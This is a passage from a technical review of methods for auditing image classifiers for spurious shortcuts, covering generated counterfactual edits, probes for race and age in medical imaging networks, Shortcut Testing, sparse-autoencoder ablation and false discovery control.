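Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on the second rule because it stops after finding one feature. That can't explain why it found neither feature for three of the models. The agent may have learned little from single edits, as can happen when a ruler and ink can substitute for each other. For a model that responded to wooden benches or to benches on beaches, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". With only five models per rule, the true success rates could be very different from 80% and 20%.

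The generator's bias also affected the search. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, it almost always produced a man. Li and colleagues exaggerated and reversed this bias while SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. SAIA identified this reliance each time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men because it had fewer pictures of women for comparison. SAIA also did worse on models that reversed a stereotype, such as a tie detector that favoured women.

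Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. To check the descriptions, they compared scores for real photographs with and without the reported feature:

| Model and object | Reported feature | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
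| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences all go in the predicted direction, which makes it less likely that they are quirks of generated images. But the real photographs show different scenes, so pedestrians on crosswalks may be larger, closer to the camera or less hidden by cars than other pedestrians. Erasing the crosswalk from the same photographs would test the claim more directly.

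### Searching with prompts alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs even less access, using only the classifier's output probabilities and no training images. A language model writes a prompt, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture. The language model then revises the prompt to raise the score, and the cycle repeats for up to 1,000 rounds.

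UNBOX looks for shortcuts by generating pictures, starting from a general prompt such as "a picture of a bird". Whenever a picture scores high for the class of interest, another model lists five things in it, and UNBOX ranks these by how often they appear. When tested on a classifier for Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird, UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

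These answers match the known bias of the dataset, but an image generator prompted for a duck will often draw a pond too, so a classifier that used only the bird could produce the same list. Carnemolla and colleagues also sorted the training images into groups using the descriptions and retrained the classifier, which then reached 88.6% accuracy on its worst group. This shows that the descriptions capture a pattern in the data. To show that the classifier relies on water, an auditor would have to change the background behind the same bird, or at least run UNBOX on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds and check that "water" disappears from the list.

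### One opaque model explaining another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that methods that use generated images to explain a classifier explain one black box with another. When a generated image changes a prediction, it can be hard to tell whether the image reflects the classifier's decision rule, what the generator learned about how images look, or an accident of the search.

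They measured how far generated edits strayed from the originals, using 560 brain scans that a tumour classifier had labelled healthy and 277 skin images that a lesion classifier had labelled benign. They tested two generators, a GAN (the model family that includes StyleGAN2) and a diffusion model. The GAN changed the classification of most brain scans, but by two pixel-based measures, each edit differed more from its original than 99% of pairs of different scans in the dataset differed from each other. The edited scans were also unusually similar to one another, as if the GAN had learned one standard transformation that worked on everything. Some of the diffusion model's outputs looked like completely different samples.

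Their own method uses no generator. It takes an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. In the second image, the method has already identified a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label when every other pixel is set to a plain value. It then shifts the pixels in a small patch of the first image towards those pixel values, in steps, until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch. The better of two versions changed the label of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, and its edited images stayed closer to the originals than the generators' images did.

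Smaller edits are easier to interpret, but they may look like nothing a camera or scanner would record. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose cases in which a small, medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis. Such edits are less useful to an auditor testing for a specific artifact, such as a ruler. A grey smudge that changes the result from "benign" to "malignant" shows that the classifier is fragile at that spot, but not that it relies on rulers. The method also finds important pixels by covering parts of images with a plain value, so it can suffer from the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured.

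The objection is strongest when the generator chooses the change, as in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues. Such an audit can only reveal features that the generator can draw, so it will miss a classifier's reliance on rulers if the generator can't draw them. The generator has less influence when the auditor specifies the edit. The score then shows how the classifier responds to the edited picture, regardless of how the picture was made. The picture may still differ from the original in more than the intended feature, but the auditor can investigate that.

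By contrast, He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, generate edits without using the classifier. Their generator learns which features distinguish two sets of images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those features. They present independence from the classifier's biases as an advantage, but it is a limitation in a search for shortcuts because those biases are what the auditor wants to find. The swapped features show what occurs together in the data, so they can at most suggest what to test.

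### Checking what an edit changed

The simplest check is to look at the edited pictures. Penzel and Denzler inspected the fur edits by hand for ten cats and ten dogs, and concluded from their failed background edits that such audits still need human oversight. Inspection catches an edit that turns a dog into another animal, but it misses changes that are too faint for people to see and that networks can still respond to.

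An auditor can also measure the side effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues had workers rate every face for attributes that the edit was supposed to leave alone, at a cost of about 520,000 ratings for the whole study. They then fitted a model of the classifier's errors, which in its simplest form is

error = β₀ + β₁ × (short hair) + β₂ × (dark skin) + … + noise

with one term for each recorded attribute. β₁ estimates the effect of short hair with the other attributes held fixed.

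Such a model can correct only for side effects that somebody recorded, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that they should have recorded earrings. Suppose shortening the hair also removes earrings from 40% of the women, and losing earrings raises the error rate by 10 percentage points. The missing earrings would then add four points to the apparent effect of hair length. The model must also leave out any consequence of the feature under test, or it will subtract part of the effect it is meant to measure.

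Control edits can reveal side effects that nobody has thought of. An auditor can make a control edit by asking a generator for an irrelevant change, at a strength that alters the pixels about as much as the edit to the suspected artifact does.

Comparison networks are as useful here as for pasted artifacts. For the dark-furred cats, the unbiased network's G was about a third of that for the network trained on dark cats and about half of that for the network trained on dark dogs. An auditor who saw only the biased networks' scores would have attributed those scores entirely to the planted association.

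## Changing what the model encodes

An auditor can't edit a patient's age out of a chest X-ray the way they can cut a ruler out of a skin photograph. Age may show in the bones, heart and lungs at once, and nobody knows which pixels carry information about a patient's recorded race. An auditor could use a generator to make the patient look ten years older, but it would be hard to check that nothing else in the X-ray had changed. Differences between hospitals and scanners cause the same difficulty.

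For such attributes, researchers can work on the network's internal representation instead of the image. They can measure how well it encodes the attribute, retrain the network to encode the attribute more or less strongly, or delete part of the representation and see how the output changes.

### Probing a frozen network

A probe is a small predictor trained on a larger network's internal representation. To build one, a researcher:

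1. trains a network for its main task, such as detecting disease;
2. freezes its weights and removes the last layer, which turns the final internal numbers into a score;
3. trains a new last layer to predict the attribute, such as age, from the same numbers;
4. tests the new layer on other patients.

If the new layer predicts the attribute better than chance, the representation encodes it.

Probing became contentious after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists are not thought able to do. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers couldn't find the cause. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. Even with images shrunk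 to four by four pixels, predictions were better than chance.

These networks had been trained to predict race, so they don't show what a disease classifier does. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) addressed this with a probe in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the work. They trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then froze it and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC for distinguishing each group from all other patients was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 paper likewise says that models "appear to make use of this capability", but that the study did not establish any new disparities in performance.

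*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were poorer, did not carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. How easily networks can predict race may therefore vary with the type of scan.

### What a successful probe proves

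In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) accept that race can be predicted from these representations but reject the conclusion that disease classifiers use it. They argue that two tasks can use the same internal numbers and combine them differently.

A probe can predict race perfectly from a network's internal values even when the network's disease score doesn't depend on race. Suppose a network computes two numbers, a and b, and its disease score is a + b. A probe predicts race perfectly from a − b, the race value. A patient with a = 3 and b = 1 has a disease score of 4 and a race value of 2. Switching to a = 1 and b = 3 changes the race value to −2 but leaves the disease score at 4.

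Glocker and colleagues also probed networks that could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. The table shows the AUC for predicting race in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
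| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet its features predicted race as well as those of the disease classifiers. Training for disease detection had added almost nothing that the probe could use. Without a baseline of this kind, the 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues found is weak evidence of what their classifier had learned.

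Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the network actually used race and sex to predict disease. They trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for disease stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary network's, so training on race and sex labels as well hardly helped. In its representation, disease, sex and race mostly varied along different directions, as in the example with a + b and a − b.

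The evidence was less reassuring for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. With the same cut-off for both groups, the ordinary network detected 77% of effusions in White patients and 71% in Black patients. The gap stayed at six points after Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set to balance race, age and the frequency of disease. Resampling removed most of the gaps for the label "no finding", which suggests those came from the make-up of the test set. They found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but they warn that their visual comparisons could miss a weak connection.

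They are right that the probe doesn't show that the model uses what it encodes, but their own results don't rule that out. By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-ray, skin and eye images encode age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. But the training data could cause a model both to encode an attribute more strongly and to be less fair. A better test would change the encoding and measure the effect on fairness.

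### Turning the encoding up and down

Shortcut Testing does this by training many versions of the same classifier. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gave a chest X-ray network a second output, or head, that predicts the patient's age. Both heads read the same internal representation. During training, each head produces a gradient, a set of instructions for adjusting the shared weights to reduce that head's errors, and the researchers scale the one from the age head:

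update to shared weights = disease gradient + λ × age gradient

Training makes the representation more useful for predicting age when λ is positive and less useful when λ is negative. When λ is zero, the age head has no influence, so the result is the ordinary disease classifier. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 values of λ.

A fresh probe on each frozen network predicted age, and its average error in years measured how strongly the network encoded age. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 11.9 for an ordinary effusion classifier. Guessing the average age every time gave 13.6, so the effusion classifier encoded age, but weakly.

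To measure unfairness, they fitted one curve for how the chance of a positive verdict changes with age among patients who have the condition, and another among patients who don't. If b₁ and b₀ are the slopes of these two logistic curves, the unfairness score, which they call separation, is

s = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2

A score of 0 means neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A ten-year difference in age changes the odds of a positive verdict by a factor of about e^(10s), so s = 0.02 corresponds to a 22% difference in the odds per decade.

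The final step is to compute the rank correlation, across the trained networks, between how strongly each network encodes age and how unfair it is. If encoding age causes unequal errors, the networks that encode it more strongly should be less fair.

### Effusion, cardiomegaly and acne

In the original data, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without. Brown and colleagues made a biased version by dropping mainly older patients without effusions and younger patients with effusions, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They also made a balanced version by matching the ages of the two groups. They then applied the method to race in a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and to age in a skin classifier's detection of acne.

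| Task | Attribute | Measure of encoding | Correlation with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | Error in years | −0.224 | 0.0156 |
| Effusion, stronger age link | Age | Error in years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced ages | Age | Error in years | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | AUC | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | Error in years | −0.177 | 0.0746 |

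The correlations with unfairness have opposite signs because encoding is measured differently for age and race. The measure for age is an error in years, which is larger when the network encodes age weakly. The measure for race is AUC, which is higher when the network encodes race strongly. The −0.668 for age and the 0.469 for race therefore both mean that networks with stronger encoding tended to be less fair.

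The effusion results are what we would expect if the method works. Strengthening the link between age and disease made the correlation much stronger, and balancing the ages removed it. The researchers had controlled how useful age would be as a shortcut, so they partly knew what the method should find.

The same experiment shows that the strength of a network's age encoding is, by itself, a poor guide to how unfair the network is. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so a probe would have found age about equally well in all of them. The 24 trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, with an average unfairness score of 0.0016, or a difference of about 1.6% per decade. The 43 trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or about 47% per decade.

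Acne detection appears to show the reverse, unfairness without a shortcut. In the skin dataset, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The classifier encoded age fairly strongly, with an age-prediction error of 9.58 years, and it was much worse at detecting acne in older people. Its unfairness score ranged from 0.0576 to 0.0755 over five ordinary training runs, higher than for the biased effusion networks. Changing how strongly the network encoded age had no statistically significant effect on fairness, although an auditor who knew only the earlier results would probably have blamed an age shortcut.

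Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes. A condition can look different in different groups, a dataset may contain too few examples from some groups, and label or image quality may vary. If acne in older people looks unusual and is rare in the training data, a classifier could miss it without using age at all. The remedy would then be to add more pictures of acne in older patients, rather than to make the network encode age less.

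The acne experiment found no clear evidence of a shortcut, but it is only weak evidence against one. The acne correlation has the same sign as the correlation for the original effusion data and is not much smaller in magnitude. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from its p-value, runs from −0.36 to 0.02, which includes the effusion correlation of −0.224. The effusion correlation is significant at the 5% level and the acne correlation is not, but the data don't show that the two differ.

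### Limits of testing retrained networks

Shortcut Testing involves training a family of new networks rather than examining the one in use. With λ = 0, the training recipe is the same as the deployed classifier's, but the weights still differ from run to run. Brown and colleagues say that their method tests whether shortcut learning is statistically present in a training setup, but doesn't measure its strength. An outside auditor needs the training data to run the test and must train over a hundred networks, which is far more work than pasting a ruler into some photographs.

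The test also measures unfairness rather than reliance. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. A network can rely on an attribute without meeting that definition. Suppose a network that ignores age detects 80% of effusions in younger patients but only 70% in older ones, whose X-rays are harder to read. If it learned to raise every older patient's score slightly, it might detect 80% in both groups. It would rely on age more, but its detection rates would be more equal. It would probably also raise more false alarms in older patients, which could partly offset the more equal detection rates in the unfairness score.

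Damage to the network could also produce a correlation. A classifier that gives random scores has equal error rates at every age, so it is perfectly fair by this measure. In the original effusion data, the networks that encoded age least were slightly fairer but also less accurate overall. Part of the −0.224 correlation might come from networks becoming less accurate for everyone. Brown and colleagues limited this problem by excluding networks with an AUC below 0.8. Damage is also a less likely explanation for the cardiomegaly results, where some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

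A null result means little if varying λ hardly changed the encoding, so the auditor has to check that the probes' errors cover most of the range between the best and worst possible values. Small patient groups can also make the unfairness score too noisy to show a correlation.

The method could be adapted to an artifact that is hard to edit, such as the traces left by a hospital's scanner. The second head would predict the hospital, and the unfairness score would compare error rates between hospitals. For rulers, inserting or removing them takes less work and measures reliance more directly.

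### Thirteen detectors on the same representation

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests a network's embeddings for an attribute. It includes more than 20 methods, and the researchers benchmarked 13 that need only the embeddings and labels. Some are probes, and others compare groups statistically, look for clusters, or measure fairness or how easily a simple model learns different groups.

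Researchers generated artificial embeddings for two groups of people to measure how often these detectors raise false alarms. In the null datasets, the groups did not differ. In the others, a few of the embedding values were higher in one group, by 0.2 to 2 standard deviations. Twelve of the detectors could run on these data.

Three of the twelve detectors flagged every null dataset. One looks for a direction that separates the groups, one looks for a small subset of numbers that is sufficient for a prediction, and one checks for demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions. An auditor who used any of these alone would report a shortcut in every model. Cajas and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least seven detectors to agree. This rule raised no false alarms on the null data and caught every difference of 0.5 standard deviations or more, but it missed the difference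 of 0.2, which only five detectors flagged.

Only five of the twelve detectors affect the seven-vote rule in these artificial data, because three always flag and four never do. Reaching seven therefore takes four of those five. In larger embeddings, with 512 numbers per image, two more detectors flagged all the null data, so any two of the remaining three would have been enough for a false alarm.

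The rule would also have missed obvious encoding in real X-rays. A probe identified patients' sex almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.990, from the MIMIC-CXR embeddings of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. Only six of the 13 detectors flagged sex, including the three that flag everything. For age and race, at most five detectors flagged any network's embeddings on that dataset. Counting detectors gives equal weight to one that is nearly always right and one that carries no information, so it would be better to weight each detector by its performance on data with a known answer.

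In these clinical tests, the probes flagged sex for most networks but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is encoded in a weaker, less linear form. However, the new linear last layers that Glocker and colleagues trained did predict race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80 for the trained networks. Glocker and colleagues used over 76,000 scans for training, while the clinical tests used about 2,000 images or fewer. The small sample or the threshold for a flag could explain the difference, so a failed probe is weak evidence that an attribute is absent.

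Even a perfect version of this software would measure only whether the embeddings encode the attribute, by testing whether the two remain associated among images with the same label. It wouldn't examine how a particular disease classifier turns those embeddings into a score. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding a sensitive attribute does not necessarily imply causal reliance or harm.

### Deleting a direction

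Ablation means removing part of a network's representation and measuring the effect on its output. A linear classifier computes its score by multiplying each internal number by a weight and adding up the results, which can be written as w·x. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents the attribute, deleting it from x gives

x′ = x − (u·x)u

and the score changes by −(u·x)(w·u). If w·u is zero, the classifier ignores that direction however much information it contains. In the example with a + b and a − b, deleting the race direction would leave every disease score unchanged.

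In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers reuse for many tasks. They tested six networks on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using ten findings, such as effusion, and 24 patient attributes. For each combination of network, finding and attribute, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear model could predict from the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to removing the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. They then trained a new linear classifier for the finding and measured how much the AUC fell.

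| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex more strongly than any other attribute, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict from the embeddings, yet removing it had the largest effect. The size of the effect depended mostly on how closely an attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variance.

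The large effect of heart failure isn't evidence of a shortcut. Heart failure often causes fluid to collect in and around the lungs, and two of the ten findings were edema and effusion. A direction that separates patients with heart failure from others will partly represent that fluid, so deleting the direction also deletes signs of the disease. An auditor has the same problem when removing a chest drain from an image also erases the edge of the lung.

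The small effects of sex and race also need careful interpretation, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each deletion. If the original classifier had used race as a substitute for a medical sign that other internal numbers also carried, the new classifier could use those numbers instead and lose no accuracy. The near-zero fall in accuracy therefore shows that a linear classifier does not need the linear information about race. To find out whether the original classifier used that information, an auditor would have to score the altered embeddings with the original weights.

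The deletion was also incomplete, because a small nonlinear network could still predict sex and race from the altered embeddings, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A linear classifier can't use this remaining information in the same way, but retraining the whole network for a new task might produce a model that can. When Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear deletion on five attributes, deleting sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as the effect of deleting heart failure.

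Removing race hardly changed the inequality between racial groups either. The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. This result and the cardiomegaly result of Brown and colleagues, in which networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, can both be correct because the two studies measured fairness differently. Brown and colleagues retrained whole networks for one finding and compared error rates at a cut-off, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the networks frozen and averaged AUC gaps over ten findings. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different rates of false alarms at a shared cut-off.

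### Switching off a single feature

A direction fitted to an attribute's labels may combine several things that the network computes separately. Sparse autoencoders try to pull these apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a network's internal numbers x from a long list of features z, of which only a few may be active at once:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … 

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one feature in the image. Researchers name a feature, for example "curve" or "animal forehead", by looking at the images or patches that activate it most. To switch the feature off, they change its strength, put the altered numbers back into the original network and run the rest of the network with its weights unchanged. Unlike Shortcut Testing, this tests the trained model itself.

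The value that replaces an ablated feature affects the result, just as the fill does when an auditor removes an object from a picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets the feature to its median over the dataset rather than always to zero. If a feature has a median of 0.4 and reaches 2.0 in one image, the ablation subtracts 1.6 times the feature's direction. The result should be closer to the values the network usually handles than if the feature were set to zero.

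*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared this kind of intervention with an edit to the image. The researchers trained a network to recognise types of aircraft, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its last stage of features. Blurring the image regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the aircraft type more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and changed none of the network's final predictions.

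Blurring a region also removes details that other features represent, so it could have a large effect even if the selected feature contributed little. The network may also spread its evidence over many features, so that removing one leaves enough for the same answer. The researchers conclude that individual features are not necessarily clean or decisive causes of a prediction. An auditor who switches off one "ruler" feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the classifier ignores rulers.

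The feature's name may be wrong as well. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that vision transformers mix information from across the image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be what activated it. They traced each feature back to the patches that drove it and checked the result by inserting those patches into images. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

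An auditor could check a "ruler" feature in the same way, by pasting rulers into photographs and seeing whether the feature responds. But the edited photographs would also show directly whether the classifier's score changes. Ablation is more useful when the attribute can't be edited, as with age or recorded race, though it is also hardest to confirm what a feature represents in those cases.

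## False alarms and harmless features

An audit raises a false alarm if it reports that a classifier relies on rulers when the classifier ignores them. An audit can also detect real reliance but wrongly call it harmful. Better statistics can reduce false alarms, but judging harm requires knowing where and how people will use the classifier.

Some false alarms come from flawed methods, such as attribution maps that highlight tags the classifier doesn't use or detectors that flag null data. Others occur even when every test works as intended, because auditors test many features.

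### How false flags add up

Suppose an automated tool proposes 200 candidate features, of which the classifier uses 10. The auditor's test detects 80% of the features in use and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it therefore flags 8 of the 10 used features and 9.5 of the other 190, so about 54% of its flags are wrong.

That percentage depends heavily on how many of the listed candidates the classifier uses. If it used 100 of the 200, the same test would produce 80 correct flags and 5 false ones, so only about 6% of the flags would be wrong.

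A classifier that uses none of the suspected artifacts is still likely to fail at least one test if many tests are run. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the false-positive rate of each test. With α = 0.05, this chance is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

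The strictest remedy is to divide α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5% but misses many real effects. Most auditors who correct for multiple tests instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false:

FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

V is the number of false flags and R is the number of all flags. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to flags on groups of people:

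1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th p-value a limit of (k/m) × α.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that feature and every feature above it in the list.

The table applies this to made-up p-values for eight artifacts, with α = 0.05.

| Rank | Artifact | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
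| 2 | Coloured patch | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | Ruler | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No |
| 4 | Ink | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | Hair | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | Gel border | 0.20 | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | Gel bubbles | 0.45 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | Clinic logo | 0.80 | 0.05 | No |

Ink is the last artifact within its limit, so the auditor flags the first four, including the ruler, even though it exceeded its own limit. If the classifier used none of the eight, a cut-off of 0.022 would produce about 8 × 0.022 = 0.18 false flags on average. That is 4.4% of the four flags, just under the 5% target. Without a correction, the auditor would also have flagged hair. If the auditor had divided α by eight, they would have flagged only the frame.

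In the example with 200 candidates, the correction would reduce the share of false flags to about 5%. But if the test statistic follows a bell curve, the auditor would find only about three of the ten features the classifier uses, instead of eight.

The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways. It assumes a fixed list of tests, but automated auditors often choose each new test based on earlier results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) notes that earlier work on such systems has not systematically assessed how reliable their findings are. The paper points to methods based on e-values, which measure evidence much as the gambler's wealth does in Teneggi and Sulam's tests.

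### False discovery control for parts of a photograph

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, apply these ideas to image regions. In the faster of their two tests, the auditor inpaints a region and records z, the fall in the score for the predicted class. If the region doesn't matter, z is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many large positive values are due to chance. The test flags every region with z of at least c, where c is the smallest value that satisfies

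(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −c) / (number with z ≥ c) ≤ α

The researchers ran this test on 50 photographs with α = 0.2. It flagged 72 of the 222 regions they had drawn by hand. With 72 flags, the rule allows at most 13 regions with an equally large change in the opposite direction.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than a 20% limit, even though 20% was the target. Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate stays below N times the target when each photograph has up to N regions. With 222 regions in 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the proven limit is 100% or higher. The evidence from simulations is better, with the rate below 20% in 15 of 16 settings and at 21.2% in the other.

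Correcting for multiple tests does not remove false alarms caused by bad edits. In a photograph of an airship, the test flagged a patch of empty sky. Replacing the patch lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.97 to 0.81, while replacing the airship itself lowered it to 0.05. The drop from replacing the sky was real, but it was caused by the fill, which the researchers could see looked unrealistic.

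Choosing the wrong control edit also causes false alarms. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a system that proposes shortcuts based on a classifier's mistakes. It confirms a shortcut if the relevant edit changes the output significantly more than simple pixel edits do, after a correction for multiple tests. Alavi tested the system with 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, and it confirmed 10. When he used placebos as the control edits instead, it confirmed none of them, and its real findings from the first round didn't change. He chose these controls after seeing the failure, so they still need to be tested on new data.

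### Why significance is not enough

Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output depends on all its inputs, so changing any feature changes the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a feature has no effect at all is therefore always false, and an auditor with enough images can reject it for any feature.

Suppose pasting in a ruler raises the score by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between images. With 100 images, the standard error is 0.003, so the effect can't be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.0003, and the effect is almost seven times that. This is overwhelming evidence that the shift is real, but it would change hardly any diagnoses. The background effects in Penzel and Denzler's cat and dog networks were also statistically clear but small.

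An auditor can avoid flagging effects too small to matter by choosing the smallest effect that does matter, say 0.02, before running the test. The choice depends on how many of the classifier's scores lie close to its cut-off. If the whole confidence interval lies above 0.02 or below −0.02, the auditor flags the feature. If the whole interval lies between those values, that is evidence that any reliance is too small to matter. Any other result is inconclusive. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a similar approach for gaps between groups, along with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

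Auditors often report inconclusive results as if they showed no effect. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of models that rate images, found some small shifts that went in the same direction in all five runs but never reached statistical significance. It reports them as underpowered results, not as evidence of neutrality.

### A definition of harm

Even a large, well-established effect may do no damage. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object itself is absent. They describe two types:

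- In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a label too widely, such as "hummingbird" for an empty bird feeder.
- A spurious shared feature appears with two classes but more often with one. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but mostly with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

They looked for harmful features in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input:

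1. For each class, they used principal component analysis to split the network's score into components that capture how the training photographs differ. One hummingbird component responded to feeders, which were visible in 15% of the photographs.
2. For each of the 128 components that varied most, they started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase that component.
3. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.
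4. A person looked at each image, the five training photographs with the highest values and Grad-CAM maps of all six. The person marked the component if they consistently showed something other than the object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The first labeller marked 337 components, and a second labeller's check reduced these to 322 across 233 classes. The earlier Salient ImageNet project, which looked for any spurious feature, had found 630 in 357 classes. The two projects used different networks and procedures, so comparing their counts doesn't show how many spurious features are harmless.

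Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of nine million photographs for pictures containing a feature but not the object. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 pictures and measured how well classifiers separated these from real pictures of the class. The average AUC was 0.63 for the network used in the search, 0.80 for ConvNeXt-L, a larger network trained on the same data, and 0.92 for a vision transformer that had first trained on a bigger collection.

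The search had therefore found errors shared by more than one network. But because a picture could enter the collection only if at least two of four classifiers had mislabeled it, the scores don't show how often an ordinary photograph of a bird feeder would fool a classifier.

### What the definition misses

A feature can do harm without triggering a class on its own. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to a skin classifier's logit. On bare skin with a logit of −4, the ruler raises the score from 0.02 to 0.05, so it isn't harmful by this definition. Beside a borderline mole with a logit of −0.5, the same ruler raises the score from 0.38 to 0.62 and changes the diagnosis.

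The definition can also miss a feature whose absence harms one group of people. Suppose a classifier partly relies on rulers, so it detects 90% of melanomas photographed with a ruler and 60% of the others. If one clinic never uses rulers, the classifier will miss more of the melanomas there, even if a ruler on healthy skin never triggers a diagnosis.

Conversely, some features that meet the definition do little harm. Labelling an empty feeder "hummingbird" hardly matters in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it could ruin a bird survey that relies on automatic cameras.

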